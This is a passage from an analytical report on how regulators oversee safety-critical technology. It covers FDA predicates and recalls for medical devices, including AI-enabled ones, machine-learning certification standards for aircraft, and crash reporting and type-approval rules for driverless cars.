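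Makers had since recalled three of the ancestors because flaws in their design or materials had seriously harmed patients. Each had been on sale for three to five years before its recall, long enough for other makers to use it as a predicate. Of the 74 recent meshes with known predicates, 12 descended from at least one of the three. These 12 may not have had the same flaws, because a later maker may have changed the faulty part. The public summaries often contain too little detail to tell whether one did.

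The FDA eventually tightened the requirements for some meshes. As reports of harm rose, it began issuing warnings in 2008, and in 2014 it issued orders to move two of the 37 groups of mesh, both for pelvic organ prolapse, from class II to class III. Makers had to apply for premarket approval for meshes already on sale as well as for new ones, so the change included a review of earlier approvals.

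### New devices with recalled predicates

A recalled device can usually still serve as a predicate. The law bars this only if the FDA has removed the device from the market on its own initiative, or if a judicial officer has found it misbranded or adulterated. Makers carry out most recalls voluntarily, so the recalled devices remain a legal basis for new clearances. The FDA ranks recalls in the opposite order from devices, so a class I recall is the most serious and means that the product is likely to cause serious harm or death.

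Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, measured how often a seriously defective device has a seriously defective predicate. They began with the 156 cleared devices that had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021, 44 of which had also had an earlier class I recall. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44.1%) had relied on a predicate with a class I recall of its own.

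Makers had used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for a total of 265 newer devices, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a class I recall. Kadakia and colleagues then compared devices that had recalled predicates with matched controls. The risk of a class I recall was 6.40 times as high with a recalled predicate (95% confidence interval, 3.59 to 11.40).

The 44.1% figure alone is weak evidence, because it covers only devices that failed and doesn't show how often successful ones rely on recalled predicates. The comparison with controls is much better evidence, but a device and its predicate may share other risks besides a design flaw, such as a factory with poor quality control or a use in which any fault is dangerous. Matching can reduce that problem but is unlikely to remove it. The cause may not matter much to an FDA reviewer, since a recalled predicate is a useful warning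 in any case.

A larger analysis in the same issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* covered 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, makers had recalled 11.4% of them, counting class I and the less serious class II recalls. Only 6.1% had cited a predicate with an ongoing recall. This is far below 44.1% because it is a share of all cleared devices, most of which were never recalled. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8), but made up only 0.8% of the total. Devices with newer predicates also had slightly more recalls. So did devices with more predicates, which fits the concern about combining features.

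That last result weakens the case for a policy the FDA had considered. In November 2018 the agency announced that it wanted makers to use more recent predicates, and it thought about publishing a list of devices cleared against predicates more than ten years old. After public comments, the FDA accepted that age was a poor guide. An old implant may have a long record of safe use, while newer software may have better protection against hackers.

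The draft guidance of 7 September 2023 proposed four other criteria. A maker should prefer a predicate that was tested with well-established methods, still performs as expected in use, has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use, and has had no design-related recall. For a new infusion pump, for example, the maker should avoid a predicate with many reports of battery failures that caused serious injuries. If no better predicate exists, the maker should explain how the new device addresses the known problem.

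This would link recalls to new clearances only weakly. Even in its final form, the guidance would not bind makers or change the legal test, so the FDA could still clear a device that relied on a recalled predicate. It also does not provide for a review of devices that the FDA cleared before their predicate's recall. The agency has not treated the guidance as urgent either. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* left the final version on an "under construction" list, below two lists of priorities for the year to September 2026.

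### Why a stricter route can have more recalls

Dubin and colleagues tracked recalls through the end of 2019 for 28,556 devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017. Devices that had gone through clinical trials were recalled more often than those cleared by comparison with existing devices, although trials might be expected to reduce recalls.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
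| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalls | 5,218 | 144 |
| Share of devices with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Share of devices with a class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

510(k) devices accounted for 97% of recalls, but they also made up 99% of the devices studied. After adjusting for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval had 2.74 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. The hazard is the rate at which devices that have not yet been recalled have their first recall. For class I recalls, the ratio was 7.30, with a wide confidence interval (4.39 to 12.13) because only 16 devices with premarket approval had such a recall.

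Devices that need premarket approval are riskier because their faults can do more harm, not because they go through clinical trials. A fault that is a nuisance in a wheelchair may be fatal in a pacemaker. The FDA also more often requires makers of these devices to keep studying them after approval, so more of their faults are found.

Measured recall rates also depend on how the FDA keeps its records. When a maker changes a device that has premarket approval, the agency usually treats the change as a supplement and lists any resulting recall under the original approval. A significant change to a 510(k) device needs its own clearance and counts as a new device. Dubin and colleagues suspect that some earlier researchers counted supplements as separate devices. One team counted nearly 6,000 approved devices over nine years and estimated the chance of a class I recall at 0.45%. Dubin's team counted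 310 over ten years, more than 5% of which had a class I recall. Anyone who compares the failure rates of AI systems will also have to decide whether each update counts as a new product.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent birth-control implant, without a formal recall, although the FDA had repeatedly published updates about its safety. Doctors linked power morcellators, which cut up tissue inside the body, to the spread of undetected cancer, but no formal recall followed. DePuy's hip recall was only class II, yet Dubin and colleagues judged that it affected public health much more than a class I recall of a surgical stapler.

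A more recent study suggests that the stricter route to approval can miss serious problems. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports work by Maryam Mooghali of Yale and colleagues on 193 high-risk devices approved from 2014 to 2023. Of these, 35.2% had a serious recall by July 2025, typically 2.6 years after approval. The main trials had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months.

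Serious recalls were more common among devices for which the FDA had required further study after approval (40.0%) than among the rest (22.6%). The agency may have required studies for riskier devices, the studies may have uncovered more faults, or both. Either way, a regulator that judged its rules by the number of recalls could penalise the monitoring that finds problems.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

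Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, and about three-quarters are for radiology. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database for 950 of these devices in November 2024. They found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled.

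Those 60 devices accounted for 182 recall events, because the researchers counted every pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event. A fault affecting five related products could therefore add five events. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the events. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

The 43.4% is the share of recalls that came within a year of clearance. About 3.4% of AI devices had a recall within that year, and about 8.2% had one within five years. The 43.4% figure exaggerates how early AI devices fail, because many of them are new. A device cleared in January 2024 could contribute a recall in its first year but not in its third, because the researchers stopped tracking recalls in November 2024. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had little follow-up for devices cleared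 after 2022.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose public FDA summary reported no clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private companies (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too soon. But their model did not include the number of units sold, and users have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used product. Public companies made 98.7% of the recalled units.

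One proposal is for the FDA to require prospective tests, or to issue clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. With expiry dates, the FDA would have to review every earlier clearance without waiting for a recall.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question with a different method in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices authorised between November 1995 and August 2024, of which 43 had a recall, typically about 15 months after authorisation. They analysed the time to each device's recall and treated the other devices as recall-free only up to the end of the study. This handles newer devices, which have had less time to be recalled, better than a simple count does. Their Bayesian model also shrinks weak associations towards zero, which is sensible with more than 30 possible factors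 and only 43 recalled devices.

In the raw figures, recalls affected 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those for which this information was missing. After adjustment for the other factors in the model, missing information was associated with a hazard ratio of only 1.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. Under the model, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in this range, so the data are compatible with a slightly lower risk, no difference, or a risk more than three times as high.

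For a typical device with no safety reports, Ren and colleagues estimate the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% where this information is missing. The intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely, running from about 1% to 13% for devices with a study and from about 2% to 19% for those with missing information. Ren and colleagues nevertheless list missing information among the most significant factors. They had decided in advance to accept an association if its probability under the model of being in the stated direction was at least 80%. That rule allows up to a one-in-five chance of being wrong about each factor, and they tested many.

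A maker may have run a good study and published little about it, so missing information does not show that the evidence is missing. The result is a reason to ask for better documents, but it only weakly supports the claim that more clinical studies would prevent recalls. Lee and colleagues found a clearer association, though neither team could rule out that makers who test thoroughly are also more careful in other ways.

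In the newer study's strongest result, devices that combine software with a machine had 4.45 times the hazard of recall of software alone (credible interval 1.92 to 10.66), perhaps because a machine has more parts that can fail. A recall of an "AI-enabled" scanner may be unrelated to its AI.

Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, examined the causes that manufacturers gave for recalls. Software design accounted for 42% of 162 recalls of AI devices, compared with 7% of recalls of 510(k) devices generally. Software-related devices are a fairer comparison, because most 510(k) devices contain little or no software, and software design accounted for 32% of their recalls. In another 23% of the AI recalls, the manufacturer was still investigating the cause.

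### What adverse-event reports leave out

Recalls depend heavily on reports from people who make or use the devices. The FDA collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE, which includes mandatory reports from manufacturers and voluntary ones from health workers. In Europe, manufacturers issue field safety notices to tell users about corrections, and national regulators publish the notices.

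Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the notices of 18 European countries for their 903 devices. Only 77 appeared in either source. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither, though some may have had reports under a name that the search missed. For 18 devices, at least one report contained too little information to classify the problem, and nine of those 18 were recalled.

Devices with European notices were more likely to have an American recall. A notice usually announces a correction, so it may describe the same event as the recall rather than give early warning of it.

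Even complete reports would not give a failure rate, because MAUDE does not record how often people use each device. Suppose two programs for reading X-rays each have 20 reports of missed fractures. If one has read 10,000 X-rays and the other 10 million, their reported failure rates differ by a factor of 1,000. A more widely used program may have more reports and still be much safer. Dubin and colleagues could not adjust their recall figures for usage, and they add that the FDA warns of inaccurate and incomplete data in MAUDE.

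An AI device can also lose accuracy gradually without anything breaking. A hospital may buy a different scanner or start treating older patients, so that its images no longer resemble those the developer used for training. A program might find 90 of every 100 tumours when the hospital installs it and only 80 two years later. It would then miss twice as many, but because it always missed some, no single miss would look like a malfunction worth reporting. The hospital would discover the decline only by comparing many of the program's results with patients' confirmed diagnoses.

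Some errors go unnoticed. If a program marks a scan as normal and the radiologist agrees, doctors who find a tumour a year later may assume that it is new. A false alarm can be just as hard to recognise, because a biopsy that finds nothing looks like ordinary caution. Aviation investigators rarely have this problem, because an airliner crash is obvious.

Makers may also fix faults without leaving a public record. Lee and colleagues had to exclude software updates that makers did not label as recalls. Such an update can protect patients sooner than a formal recall would, but other makers cannot learn from it, and the FDA may not learn that it missed a problem when it cleared the device.

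### Approving updates in advance

Seeking a new clearance for each significant change slows makers that could improve their software every few months. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA instead reviews specified future changes when it reviews the device. The plan describes each kind of change, the method for developing and testing it, and the risks it might create.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the FDA's final guidance of 18 August 2025 on such plans for AI devices. Once the FDA accepts a plan, the maker can release the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each. Plans are available for 510(k) clearance, premarket approval, and the "De Novo" route, which is for new kinds of device with no predicate.

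A hypothetical program looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's list. Its plan covers one kind of change, retraining it to work with more makes of scanner. Each new version must pass two tests on scans the maker kept out of the training data. The maker calculates a 95% confidence interval for the share of bleeds the program finds. The lower end of that interval must be at least 88% for all scanners together and at least 85% for each newly added make.

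The retrained version finds 460 of 500 bleeds, or 92%. When a program finds a proportion p of n bleeds, the interval extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The interval extends 2.4 percentage points below the program's overall score, to 89.6%, so the program passes the overall test. Only 60 of the bleeds come from the new make of scanner. The program finds 54 of them, or 90%, but with so few cases the interval extends 7.6 points below the score, to 82.4%. The program fails the second test because the lower end of the interval is below 85%, even though the score itself is above it.

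The maker therefore has to collect more scans. If the program still finds 90% of bleeds, about 140 cases from the new scanner will be enough to pass, and the maker can then release the update without a new application. A real plan would also limit false alarms, because a program that flagged every scan would find every bleed. Adding the detection of blocked arteries later would require a new application, because the plan covers only new scanners.

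Any certificate for an AI system needs a rule for what happens when the product changes, and such a plan provides one. It also commits the maker to a pass mark before anyone knows the result. But the maker judges every later version by the tests the FDA accepted at the start. If the test scans do not resemble a hospital's patients, many versions can pass and still perform badly there. A maker that tries many versions on the same scans will also eventually find one that passes partly by luck, so a good plan should require fresh scans or limit the number of attempts.

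It is too early to tell whether these plans will lead to more faulty updates. In Chen and colleagues' data, makers attributed only seven of 162 recalls to software changes or how they were controlled. That is mildly reassuring, but most of those recalls came from a period when significant changes needed a new clearance, and 37 others were still under investigation.

### Monitoring AI devices in use

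A change control plan covers the maker's changes to the software but not changes in the hospital that uses it. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It recommends how and when applications should describe the maker's plans for monitoring performance after sale, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. Later that year the agency asked for public comments on how to monitor AI devices in real use, Medical Device Network reported.

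The draft was still not final on 1 October 2026, when it was almost 21 months old. It had been on the second of the FDA's two priority lists for the 2026 fiscal year. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, the head of the agency's device centre, said the agency still planned to issue the final version, MedTech Dive reported. On 1 October the FDA placed it among its top priorities for the following 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

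Regulation of generative AI, which produces text or images and can give different answers to the same question, is at an earlier stage. The FDA's advisers discussed the technology in November 2024 and November 2025. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper and invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes no requirements. Many companies had expected draft guidance instead, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The FDA then included draft guidance on generative AI in its October priorities.

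According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. There is a good case for this, because trials of high-risk devices have often ended long before the faults appeared, and no test before sale can cover everything a doctor might ask a generative system. The blog points out that under the current rules a design change triggers new checks, but a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change. It also objects that the paper does not explain how makers should derive the criteria such a device must meet.

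The exchange would be poor if monitoring meant waiting for adverse-event reports, which are least likely to reveal gradual decline and unrecognised mistakes. Hospitals or makers would have to check a regular sample of outputs against confirmed diagnoses, and someone would have to pay for this. Monitoring alone might not stop a decline, so they would also need an agreed level of performance below which the maker must correct or withdraw the device.

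The discussion paper also includes questions about devices built on another company's general-purpose model. The supplier may change the model on its own schedule and for reasons unrelated to medicine. A device maker cannot include a change in its plan without knowing about it in advance, so it would need a contract that guarantees either notice of changes or the right to keep using the version it tested.

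## Standards for machine learning in aircraft

Regulators can judge a new airliner partly by the record of similar aircraft, but they have no such record for a neural network that reads camera images for pilots. Tests alone cannot show that the network's most dangerous failures are rare enough. Ordinary aircraft software posed the same problem, which led to controls on how companies develop it. Those controls do not suit trained networks, so regulators and standards bodies are writing new ones while few such systems are flying.

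### How ordinary flight software gets approved

The main standard for software on board aircraft is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The maker first carries out a safety assessment, as Boeing did for MCAS, and the severity of the worst failure determines the software's level. Higher levels have more objectives and stricter tests.

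| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within a decision, showing that it can change the result on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |

Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if it descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up. Engineers break this requirement into smaller ones, such as how often to read the altimeter, and programmers write code for each. Testers write tests from the requirements. A reviewer can trace any line of code to its requirement and any requirement to its tests. The maker must explain or remove any line that has no requirement or that no test runs.

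The levels in DO-178C describe how much care the maker took with the software. The standard does not give a failure rate for any level, and nobody can calculate one from the level.

### Why a trained network breaks the chain

A camera system that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways could help pilots avoid entering the wrong runway. One requirement might be to read a sign correctly from 60 metres away in rain. In a conventional program, engineers would write rules for finding the sign, separating its characters and identifying each one. With a neural network, they instead collect thousands of labelled photographs, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

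No particular weight in a neural network corresponds to a condition such as "in rain" or "from 60 metres", so a reviewer can trace a requirement with those conditions only to the network as a whole. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the new standard, describes this as the gap in current certification. Training produces the detailed design, which people can neither understand directly nor trace to the system's purpose.

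Code coverage also means much less for a neural network. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, so a single photograph can run nearly every line. Testers could meet the level C requirement and learn almost nothing about whether the network misreads signs in fog. Gaps in the training photographs matter more than gaps in code coverage, because a network trained without pictures of signs partly covered by snow may still give a confident answer when it encounters one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) made the same point in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, writing that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

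### The replacement and its status in late 2026

SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, formed a joint committee with EUROCAE in 2019. The committee's standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It adds rules for the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more trained models together with the data processing they need. The existing standards will still apply to the rest of the aircraft.

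The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any model that the safety assessment places above level C. The committee received about 1,800 comments in an SAE ballot that ended in April 2025. In August 2025, it expected to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026.

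The level C limit is sensible, but its value depends on the quality of the safety assessment. Boeing rated MCAS "major", which corresponds to level C, on the assumption that pilots would step in. The maker of a sign reader could similarly assume that pilots will notice a misread sign. The first issue of ED-324 does not cover human factors, which are the subject of a separate EUROCAE report with the same target date.

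EASA calls its approach "learning assurance". The maker must provide evidence from its data, training and tests that the model performs as intended, including on inputs it has not seen. EASA also sorts AI systems by how much they do without people. A sign reader that only informs the pilots would be Level 1. A Level 2 system might steer the aircraft along the taxiway under the pilots' supervision, and a Level 3 system might do so with little or no supervision.

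EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them, partly in response to the EU AI Act. Comments closed on 10 March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. The *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (EASA, 2026) scheduled it for the first quarter of 2026, but EASA had not published it by September. In the same plan, EASA expects a final decision on the general requirements in 2027.

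On 3 June 2026 EASA released a draft of its third concept paper, which extends its guidance to two more difficult cases, Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August. Makers do not have to wait for the final rules, because EASA has already used its earlier concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features the ordinary rules do not cover.

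The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, separates "learned" AI, which is trained and then fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards, so it depends partly on ED-324. The roadmap is a plan and does not set requirements for makers. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a report in the US transport department's library, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The research for the report ended in September 2024.

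The European and American rules may end up fairly similar. The FAA and Boeing belonged to the group that helped EASA develop its first proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

### From operating conditions to monitoring in flight

The maker of a system that reads airport signs would begin by defining its operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. Some limits are easy to write down, such as the aircraft's maximum taxiing speed. Specifying how the conditions combine is much harder, because the camera may work in rain and in low sun but not when sunlight reflects off a wet taxiway.

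Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have a method for deriving these conditions from recorded data. In Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, each recorded condition contributes a score to any new condition. The score is close to 1 if the two are nearly identical and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The scores combine as

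α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ)

If two recorded conditions each contribute 0.5, the total is 0.75, and two contributions of 0.1 give 0.19. The new condition is inside the domain if its total reaches a threshold. If a condition known to be outside it scores too highly, the method reduces the influence of that condition's neighbours.

This method avoids a weakness of simply drawing a boundary around all the data, which can enclose combinations that nobody has observed. Christensen and colleagues tried it on artificial data and one real aviation case. A domain built this way shows where the data came from, but the maker still has to show that the network works there. The domain also cannot account for a factor that nobody recorded, such as dirt on the lens.

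The maker then has to justify its data. Four kinds of light, four kinds of weather, five ranges of distance and six types of sign make 480 combinations. A hundred test photographs of each would total 48,000, and some combinations, such as snow at dusk, might take years to collect. Even if the network read all 100 photographs of one combination correctly, the maker could conclude from the rule of three only that the error rate there was below about 3%. The photographs also need to come from different airports and days, since a hundred frames from one taxi run nearly repeat the same test.

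Verification covers new images and small disturbances, such as blur or a slight change of angle. The maker must also test the version installed on the aircraft, because engineers often simplify a network to fit the available hardware. Ordinary aviation development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA draws the whole process for machine learning as a W, which adds a similar path for data and training.

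EASA managed a research project on practical ways to meet these requirements, funded by the EU's Horizon Europe research programme. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis spent two years on it, according to EASA. The project examined whether data are complete and representative, and whether models stay reliable on new or disturbed inputs.

Mathematical proof can cover more inputs than tests can, but only for limited claims. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes Reluplex, a tool that proved ten safety properties of early collision-avoidance networks. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. A system that reads signs poses a further difficulty, because nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels count as a sign.

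In flight, the aircraft would need to detect when it had left the approved conditions and when the network's reading was implausible. A conventional program could compare each reading with an airport map and the aircraft's satellite position. If the network read "27L" where the map showed no such sign, the program would withhold the reading and alert the crew. It could still accept a wrong reading if a sign matching that reading was nearby. Frequent false alarms might also lead pilots to ignore the alerts.

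### How far the demonstrations have got

According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown that a few machine-learning systems, including one that classifies runway signs, can fit conventional development processes up to level C. These are case studies, which are easier to pass than certification of a product for sale. Above level C, standard verification methods are not enough.

A network could be used in more critical functions if conventional software checked its output. Existing aviation guidance can allow one part of a system to have a lower assurance level if an independent part protects against its errors. In principle, a level C network could therefore contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic, provided that level A software could reliably catch the network's mistakes. A second, different network is less convincing protection, because two networks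 trained on the same photographs may well misread the same sign.

The strongest demonstration so far is in collision avoidance. ACAS X, a successor to the system airliners use now, looks up its advice in a table that lists the best manoeuvre for each combination of positions and speeds. The full table is hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced horizontal version exceeds two gigabytes, but a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

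Engineers can train a network to reproduce the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong. Christensen and colleagues therefore checked the network's output for every entry and stored the correct advice wherever the output was wrong. In flight, the system checks these stored corrections first and uses the network only if it finds none. The best networks needed corrections for at most 3% of entries. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice. It gave the same advice as the original at every point listed in the table.

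An aircraft will usually be between those points, so the maker needs a further argument that the advice is correct there too. An earlier version of the method divided a simplified problem into 304,000 regions and used mathematical proof to check the whole of each one, but only with both aircraft at fixed speeds. The recent tests also used simplified systems, with tables up to 10,000 times smaller than those of the full versions.

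The bigger limitation is that this method requires a complete list of correct answers. In collision avoidance, engineers already have that list as a table, and the network only compresses it. No such table exists for camera images, and if one did, the aircraft would not need a network to read signs. The method is therefore promising for compressing known rules but does little for the harder problem of recognising things in the outside world.

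### What service could teach, and the records it would need

In one year, a hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would accumulate 300,000 hours. If none of their sign readers failed dangerously in that time, the rule of three would support a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, which is about what FAA guidance allows for a "major" failure. Supporting the limit for hazardous failures, one in 10 million hours, would take the same fleet 100 years, and supporting the limit for catastrophic failures would take 10,000 years.

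Level C is therefore roughly the highest level at which experience from a small fleet could be used to check the safety claim within a reasonable time. The committee gives a different reason for its limit, caution about new technology. The ban on learning in service also makes the claim easier to check, because all the aircraft can run the same fixed model. But if the maker retrains the model every year, much of the evidence concerns a version no longer in use.

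Some failures would also go unreported, because pilots who can see a sign may ignore a wrong reading. Airlines have generally not improved after near misses that lacked an obvious warning, and a misread sign on a quiet taxiway is easy to overlook. Ordinary flight-data recorders are little help because they store measurements such as speed and control positions, not the images the network processed.

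Operators would need to keep at least the following for each reading they wanted to investigate:

- the original image, the network's answer and any confidence score
- the version of the model and of the software that prepared the image
- the time, position, weather and light
- whether the conventional check accepted the answer, and what the crew did next
- the correct answer, once someone had established it

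Keeping only the readings that the check rejected would save storage but hide the most dangerous errors, which are the ones it accepted. Operators would also need a random sample. If each of the 100 aircraft made five flights a day and read 50 signs per flight, the fleet would produce 25,000 readings daily. Reviewing one in 1,000 would give about 9,100 checked readings a year. Even if all were correct, operators could conclude only that the error rate was below about one in 3,000.

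Software could instead compare every reading with the airport map. But if the onboard check already used the same map, neither check would detect an error in it. The reviewers need independent evidence, such as a person's judgement of the image or a later survey of the airport.

Airlines would have the images, while the maker would have the training data needed to explain a mistake. If a network misread wet signs at dusk, the maker could add photographs of such signs to the training data and retrain it. Other makers would benefit only if the case also reached the committee, which might then require every maker to test combinations of weather and light. EASA expects authorities to ask how companies will detect declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment, and says it will update its guidance as operational experience accumulates.

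EUROCAE plans to publish a report on extending ED-324 to reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027, six months after the target date for the standard itself. Few aircraft, if any, will have flown for long by then with a network certified under the standard's first issue, so there will be little operational experience to inform the report.

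## Crash reports, recalls and standards for driverless cars

Regulators are still working out how to certify neural networks for aircraft, but driverless cars that depend on such networks already carry passengers. Robotaxi companies in China and the United States had about 8,000 cars in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News. In the United States, these cars don't need federal approval of how they drive before they enter service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relies on crash reports and recalls to find and correct faults afterwards.

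### Self-certification and the crash-reporting order

US law requires carmakers to certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which is called a declaration in the international vocabulary. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and how well a car protects people in a crash, but they contain no driving test for software. Some still assume a human driver. In 2026 NHTSA proposed changes to a 1995 brake standard because driverless cars generally have no brake pedal, according to the law firm Crowell (2026). The agency also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating driverless vehicles.

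States can add their own controls. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless testing and commercial service, and can restrict or suspend them.

A maker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and recall the vehicles. For a driverless fleet, the remedy is usually an over-the-air software update, which the maker may install before filing the recall.

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 to learn of possible defects early. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and expires in April 2028. It applies only to the companies it names, which must report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

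| Deadline | Automated driving | Driver assistance that a person must supervise |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, a deployed air bag, a vehicle towed away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, except for towed vehicles |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of likely damage, or with less if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something | No report |

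Companies must report alleged crashes even if they have not verified them. The fine for failing to report fully and truthfully can reach $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA expects reports of about 5,400 crashes a year involving automated driving and 3,700 involving driver assistance.

### What the reports leave out

The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so companies don't have to report a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus or drives into a closed lane unless it hits something. In the notice *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2026), published in May, NHTSA refused requests to add near misses, because reporting them would mean extra work for companies. It also declined to require mileage data or independent verification of reports. It kept the order unchanged but plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which would reopen these questions.

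The reports do not include mileage, so they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate, just as the FDA's reports on medical devices cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that makers of driver-assistance systems may not learn of a crash if the car cannot transmit data and its owner does not contact them, so a maker with better monitoring can look worse than its competitors.

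Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the description of what happened. These would be especially useful to another maker trying to learn from the crash.

NHTSA defends the order as an early-warning system and says it can demand more information when it investigates. That is reasonable for mileage, which an investigator can request later, but less convincing for near misses, because NHTSA has to hear about an event before it can investigate.

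### Approval before sale under UN and EU rules

In the European Union, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. The EU adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles in 2022. They require makers to have a safety management system and to report how their vehicles perform in use. At first they allowed only small production runs.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two matching sets of rules for automated driving. One, UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries accept each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and the regulation becomes binding unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear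 the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had put the wait at about one month.

The other set is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the United States voted for the regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then begins its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and can decline if it gives a written reason. The American vote therefore did not require driverless cars to be approved before sale in the United States.

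Both sets of rules require makers to have an audited safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and to record and report what happens in service. They also require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This suits a technology whose failures nobody can list in advance, but it makes approval depend heavily on the judgement of the authority that reads the safety case. Under mutual recognition, one authority's mistake can put unsafe cars on the roads of many countries.

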